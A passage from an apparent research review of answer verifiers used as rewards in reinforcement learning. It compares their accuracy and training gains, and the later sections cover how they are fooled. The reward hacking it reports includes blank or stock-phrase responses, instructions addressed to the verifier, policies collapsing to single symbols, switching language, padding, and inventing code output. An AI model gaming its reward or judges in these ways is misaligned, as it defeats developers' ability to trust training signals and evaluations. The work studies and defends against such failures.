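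Some policies also tolerate a good deal of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. A slightly more accurate verifier may therefore make little difference to a Qwen policy.

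Huang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with each of two 1.5B models checking the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On such answers from DeepscaleR, their main training dataset, the trained general-verifier had 90% precision and 80% recall, compared with 70% and 50% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model not trained as a verifier. Yet the resulting policies averaged 57.0% with general-verifier and 57.3% with the DeepSeek model across six maths benchmarks.

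### Gains over rule-based checkers

The untrained model in Huang and colleagues' experiment was part of a hybrid verifier. Math-Verify judges every response first, and the language model checks only those that Math-Verify rejects. This keeps the rule-based checker's high precision and recovers some of the correct answers it misses. The same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, so the hybrid added 2.3 points, but it also increased training time by 25.7%. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate all of them.

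TinyV, a method by Xu and colleagues, works the same way, with a 1.5B verifier that is run only on the responses a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step 6% longer. They note that its false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because a verifier used this way can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can correct false negatives, but any new errors it introduces are false positives.

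| Experiment | Model that judges | Responses it judges | Gain over rules alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | xVerify-7B-I | All | 0.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Untrained 1.5B model | Those rejected by rules | 2.3 |
| TinyV | 1.5B verifier | Those rejected by rules | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | CompassVerifier-7B | All | 13.8 |

Liu and colleagues' average gain of 13.8 points is unusually large, even allowing for the experiments' different policies, questions and tests. It reflects Math-Verify's weakness more than CompassVerifier's strength, since every language model they tried beat Math-Verify by a wide margin. How the tests were marked is unlikely to explain the gain, because Math-Verify marked them, which should if anything favour a policy trained on its rewards.

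Liu and colleagues do not report how often Math-Verify erred on their training questions, so any explanation is conjecture. One obvious possible explanation is the removal of problems with integer answers. The remaining problems have answers such as fractions, roots and formulas, and Math-Verify probably rejected an unusually large share of correct responses to them. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On a general science dataset where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, training with a hybrid of Math-Verify and general-verifier gave a score 3.6 points higher than training with Math-Verify alone. That gain is also uncertain, because it amounts to about seven questions on a test of 198.

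A short training run could make the damage worse. If the policy solves a question 10% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance of including at least one correct one. If the checker rejects half of all correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, only 34% of groups contain a rewarded response, and the policy learns nothing from the rest. A policy that learns more slowly will score lower if training stops after two passes. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points over a fixed number of passes, though other training settings may account for part of the loss.

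Another possibility is that Math-Verify was badly configured for the format of the responses or reference answers in Liu and colleagues' run. Qwen2.5-7B reached 80.0% on MATH-500 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, with Math-Verify as its only reward, compared with 63.1% in Liu and colleagues' run. The policies and training questions differ, but the result shows that Math-Verify can be a much better reward than it was for Liu and colleagues. Their 13.8-point gain is therefore a poor guide to the improvement a developer would get from replacing a well-configured checker on ordinary maths questions.

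### How well accuracy predicts training results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts whether training with it will help. They report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. They cite *VerifyBench*, the benchmark paper by Yan and colleagues, for this finding. The thresholds probably refer to accuracy on that benchmark's ordinary responses, because they match the scores of two general models there, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%).

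xVerify-8B-I and CompassVerifier-7B are close to the level at which judges helped, while xVerify-0.5B-I, at 82.5%, is only just above the level at which they did harm. Its near-tie with GPT-4o in Chen and colleagues' accuracy tests is therefore no assurance that it would work as a reward. No one has located the point between 81% and 92% where harm turns to benefit, and it may well differ between policies and tasks.

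Random errors alone do not explain why the weaker judges did harm. Half of Yan and colleagues' ordinary responses are correct, so 81% accuracy gives J = 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. At that level, Rad and colleagues' model predicts slower learning but no decline. The judges may have been less accurate on the policy's own responses than on the benchmark, or their errors may have followed a pattern that the policy learned to exploit.

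A better verifier can still make a large difference when the alternative is poor. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which training stalled at a reward of 0.704 with a 4B verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30B verifier. A better verifier may also matter more as policies improve. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers miss more correct answers when stronger models write the responses, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. However, almost all the evidence comes from one family of policies, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

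## How easily verifiers are fooled

Reinforcement learning makes a policy produce more of whatever earns reward, so a verifier also has to reject responses that ordinary test sets do not contain. Liu and colleagues argue that invalid responses, such as broken-off or endlessly repeating text, are especially prone to reward hacking, which is one reason CompassVerifier has a separate verdict for them. If invalid and incorrect responses both earn zero reward, the separate verdict does not change the reward, and any protection comes from using examples to train the verifier to reject broken text. Chen and colleagues discuss reward hacking only for Math-Verify, where the policy learned to put its answers in a box.

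In the main text of their papers, neither team reports trying to fool its own verifier or comparing the verifier's rewards with a more trusted judgement during training. The final test scores rule out a complete collapse, because neither team marked the tests with its own verifier, and a policy that wrote only nonsense would have failed them. A small amount of hacking would be hard to see in these scores. Liu and colleagues made two passes over the data, so their training may also have ended before any hacking began.

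### Worthless answers to maths problems

Huang and colleagues took 471 maths problems and prepared 13 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, meaningless text, markup code and instructions addressed to the verifier. For each problem, they picked one answer of each kind at random and had the verifier compare it with the reference answer. The table gives the percentage of answers the verifier accepted for the six kinds in their main results.

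| Verifier | Type | Average of six kinds | Most successful kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Trained, discriminative | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Trained, discriminative | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Trained, generative | 14.2 | 28.5 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Trained, generative | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | General, reasoning | 18.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 4.9 | 11.5 |
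| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | General, specialised in maths | 16.4 | 37.8 |

Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by fine-tuning the DeepSeek model in the table on about 20,000 of that model's own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's.

The xVerify models are by far the hardest small models to fool. Only Qwen2.5-72B, which is 24 times the size of xVerify-3B-Ia, comes close. Its size alone does not explain why it is hard to fool, because the maths model of the same size was fooled far more often.

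A verifier with a rate near 1% may still be exploitable. Each rate is an average over several answers of the same kind, but a policy can exploit the verifier with just one that works reliably. An answer that always fooled the verifier could raise the average very little if it came up for only a few of the 471 problems.

### Responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) tested LLM judges on ten responses that contain no answer. Some are blank or only punctuation, and the others are stock phrases that usually open a solution. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 66.2% of these responses as correct, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted under 1%.

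Results for trained verifiers depended on the questions. The Tencent RLVR verifier accepted only 0.1% on the same multi-subject set, which comes from the project that trained that verifier, but 11.5% of blank responses on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions. general-verifier accepted 4.6% on average on the multi-subject set, but 66.8% of blank responses to problems from the maths dataset MATH.

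Zhao and colleagues then trained a more robust verifier, Master-RM-7B. They used the same base model and 160,000 examples as the Tencent verifier, and added 20,000 negative examples, each the opening sentence of a model's solution, labelled as wrong. On NaturalReasoning, the acceptance rate for blank responses fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, and the rate for one stock phrase fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples. Master-RM-7B also agreed with human annotators about as well as the best judges in the comparison, so the gain did not come from rejecting everything.

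The protection is incomplete, as a 32B version still accepted some punctuation-only responses about 5% of the time on NaturalReasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that the team tested the method only on fixed responses, never as a reward in training. They also describe another team's experiment, which fine-tuned a judge on responses that had fooled it and then used it in reinforcement learning. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search found responses that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

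### Why the results for Qwen2.5-72B conflict

Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of answers made of stray symbols. In Zhao and colleagues' multi-subject test, the same model accepted between 34.8% and 49.7% of blank or punctuation-only responses. Huang and colleagues used only maths problems, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B accepted one stock phrase 60% to 90% of the time across all five of their datasets, three of which cover maths.

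The difference between the prompts is a better explanation. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their prompt for untrained judges and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. They describe this prompt for their accuracy tests and presumably used it here too. Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question, the reference answer and the response. When they removed the question, the judges accepted far fewer empty responses.

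The two studies also presented the worthless text to the judges differently. Huang and colleagues labelled it as an extracted answer, and a stray symbol is plainly not the same answer as a number. Zhao and colleagues presented it as a whole response, which could well begin with a stock phrase. Huang and colleagues' judges also wrote out their reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues appear to have asked for a direct yes or no in their main test. No one has varied all these factors separately, but Zhao and colleagues' test makes the missing question the most likely main cause.

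A developer can therefore make a general judge much harder to fool by changing the prompt. But if the prompt leaves out the question, the judge can't determine whether the question required a simplified formula, or whether an angle of 45 should be read in degrees.

The prompts also affect comparisons within Huang and colleagues' table. Their trained verifiers saw the question and the untrained ones did not, so the increase from 18.4% to 22.4% after they fine-tuned the DeepSeek model may come partly from the prompt. xVerify saw the question too, so an easier prompt cannot explain its low rates.

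### Reward hacking during training

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were the same stock phrase.

Huang and colleagues looked for reward hacking by comparing the training reward with a more trusted "oracle" reward, based on GPT-4o's judgements of the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. When R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B checked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the two rewards agreed for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the maths benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text.

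The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, a harder maths set, the rewards had diverged by step 400. On a general science set they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. The best checkpoint of the science run scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4%. But on the original maths dataset, the best checkpoint was slightly better than the one trained with Math-Verify alone, so a developer who reported only that checkpoint would have missed the collapse.

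With xVerify-3B-Ia in the same role, the gap between training and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. Accuracy on AIME24 rose to 21.7% at step 550, well after the other run had failed. This is the most direct evidence that xVerify resists hacking, but it comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only five of ten runs with the same exploitable judge collapsed, so one successful run could be luck.

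GPT-4o is also an imperfect check on xVerify, which learned mostly from GPT-4o's labels and may share its mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o accepted some punctuation-only responses up to 35% of the time. If the policy had found a response that fooled both models, their rewards would have stayed close and comparing them would not have revealed the error. However, the AIME24 score rose, so widespread hacking of this kind is unlikely.

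### Whether direct verdicts protect a verifier

Huang and colleagues attribute xVerify's robustness to the fact that it gives its verdict directly, whereas a generative verifier writes out reasoning that a misleading response can steer towards acceptance. They also suggest that training on only two possible outputs teaches a verifier to ignore superficial features of the text.

Their experiment does not isolate this cause. xVerify-3B-Ia is twice the size of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, and the two differ in base model and training data. Huang and colleagues drew their training examples from 1,000 maths questions, while xVerify's training data is much more varied. Either the extra size or the greater variety could have made xVerify more robust.

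Generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning, did not always fail in training either. Two of them, general-verifier and the untrained DeepSeek model, accepted many worthless answers, but Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they used either one as part of the reward. They suggest that their policies were not strong enough to find the DeepSeek model's weaknesses.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that giving direct verdicts is not enough to make a verifier robust. The Tencent RLVR verifier gives direct verdicts but still accepted 11.5% of blank responses on one dataset. Adding 20,000 negative examples to its training data reduced that rate without changing the form of its output, so training data matters too. However, asking general judges to reason step by step did not reliably protect them and sometimes made them easier to fool, which is consistent with Huang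 and colleagues' explanation.

A better test would use one verifier in both forms. CompassVerifier would be suitable, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested how easily either form of it can be fooled.

### Why the kind of error matters more than its rate

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added chosen errors to the program's verdicts and used the altered verdicts as the reward to train OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

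Random errors of 20% and 50% mostly slowed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended somewhat lower when the verifier randomly rejected half the correct answers. Systematic false negatives also slowed it. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English. At the start of training, this meant rejecting nearly all correct answers, so J, the measure of training signal, was close to zero. Both policies still recovered, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by adding repetitive filler that caused errors in the language detector.

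False positives did far more damage when the policy could learn to trigger them. In two of the experiments, the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies:

| Word that earned reward | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| A polite opening word | 64.3 |
| The name of a programming language | 0.6 |

When the polite word earned the reward, the policy learned to start its responses with that word and then work through the sum mostly as before. Once every response contained the word, all rewards were equal and learning stopped. When the name of the programming language earned the reward, the policy learned to write code, invent the code's output and give that as its answer. The reward reinforced this habit, which replaced the correct arithmetic.

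Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that response y would get from a perfect verifier. In a group of eight responses with two correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three responses contain the trigger, C(t) is +0.19 when one of them is correct and −0.58 when all three are wrong.

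Triggers that were common at the start tended to lead to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded before doing harm, but those with a positive value could spread along with correct answers and then cause a plateau.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues found that learning plateaued when the verifier accepted any answer within a certain margin of the correct one. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, the range of wrong answers that earned reward was halved, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

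These results suggest that a checker that rejects correct answers in unusual formats is usually safer than a judge that accepts wrong answers containing a particular phrase, even if the checker makes more errors. Rule-based checkers can also have systematic false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) found that Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that were wrong under a stricter rule for stating the final answer.

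It may be possible to identify a verifier's dangerous errors before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained 4B models to explain access-control decisions, where a program can compute exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measured how often each flawed verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low.

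One verifier could not detect superfluous reasons. It scored the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time, and its scores tended to be too high. During training, the policy padded its explanations, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors only weakened learning, although the noisiest verifier scored the worse explanation higher more often, 30.8% of the time. The method predicted the type of failure better than its severity, which varied between replications.

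### Using audits to correct the reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Training makes it fall whenever

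p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

For example, suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, but the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 42%.

Such a shift can accelerate, because each update favours wrong responses of the same kind more strongly as the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows. Updates that reinforce correct responses can also make similar wrong responses more likely.

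Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and verdicts would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A developer who sees a policy answer every question with one symbol will know something is wrong, but only by using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Plausible wrong answers are much harder to spot.

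The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct. The training algorithm then adds a correction that makes the wrong responses found by the audit less likely. It first removes the part of the correction that would change how fast overall acceptance grows, so any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong responses goes to correct ones.

The team tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

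This is a small model with one planted weakness, and the audits were always right. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every kind of wrong response the policy produces. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that occasional checks may not be enough. When they used the perfect verifier on one training step in ten, it mostly fixed the plateaus but did not prevent collapse. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse.
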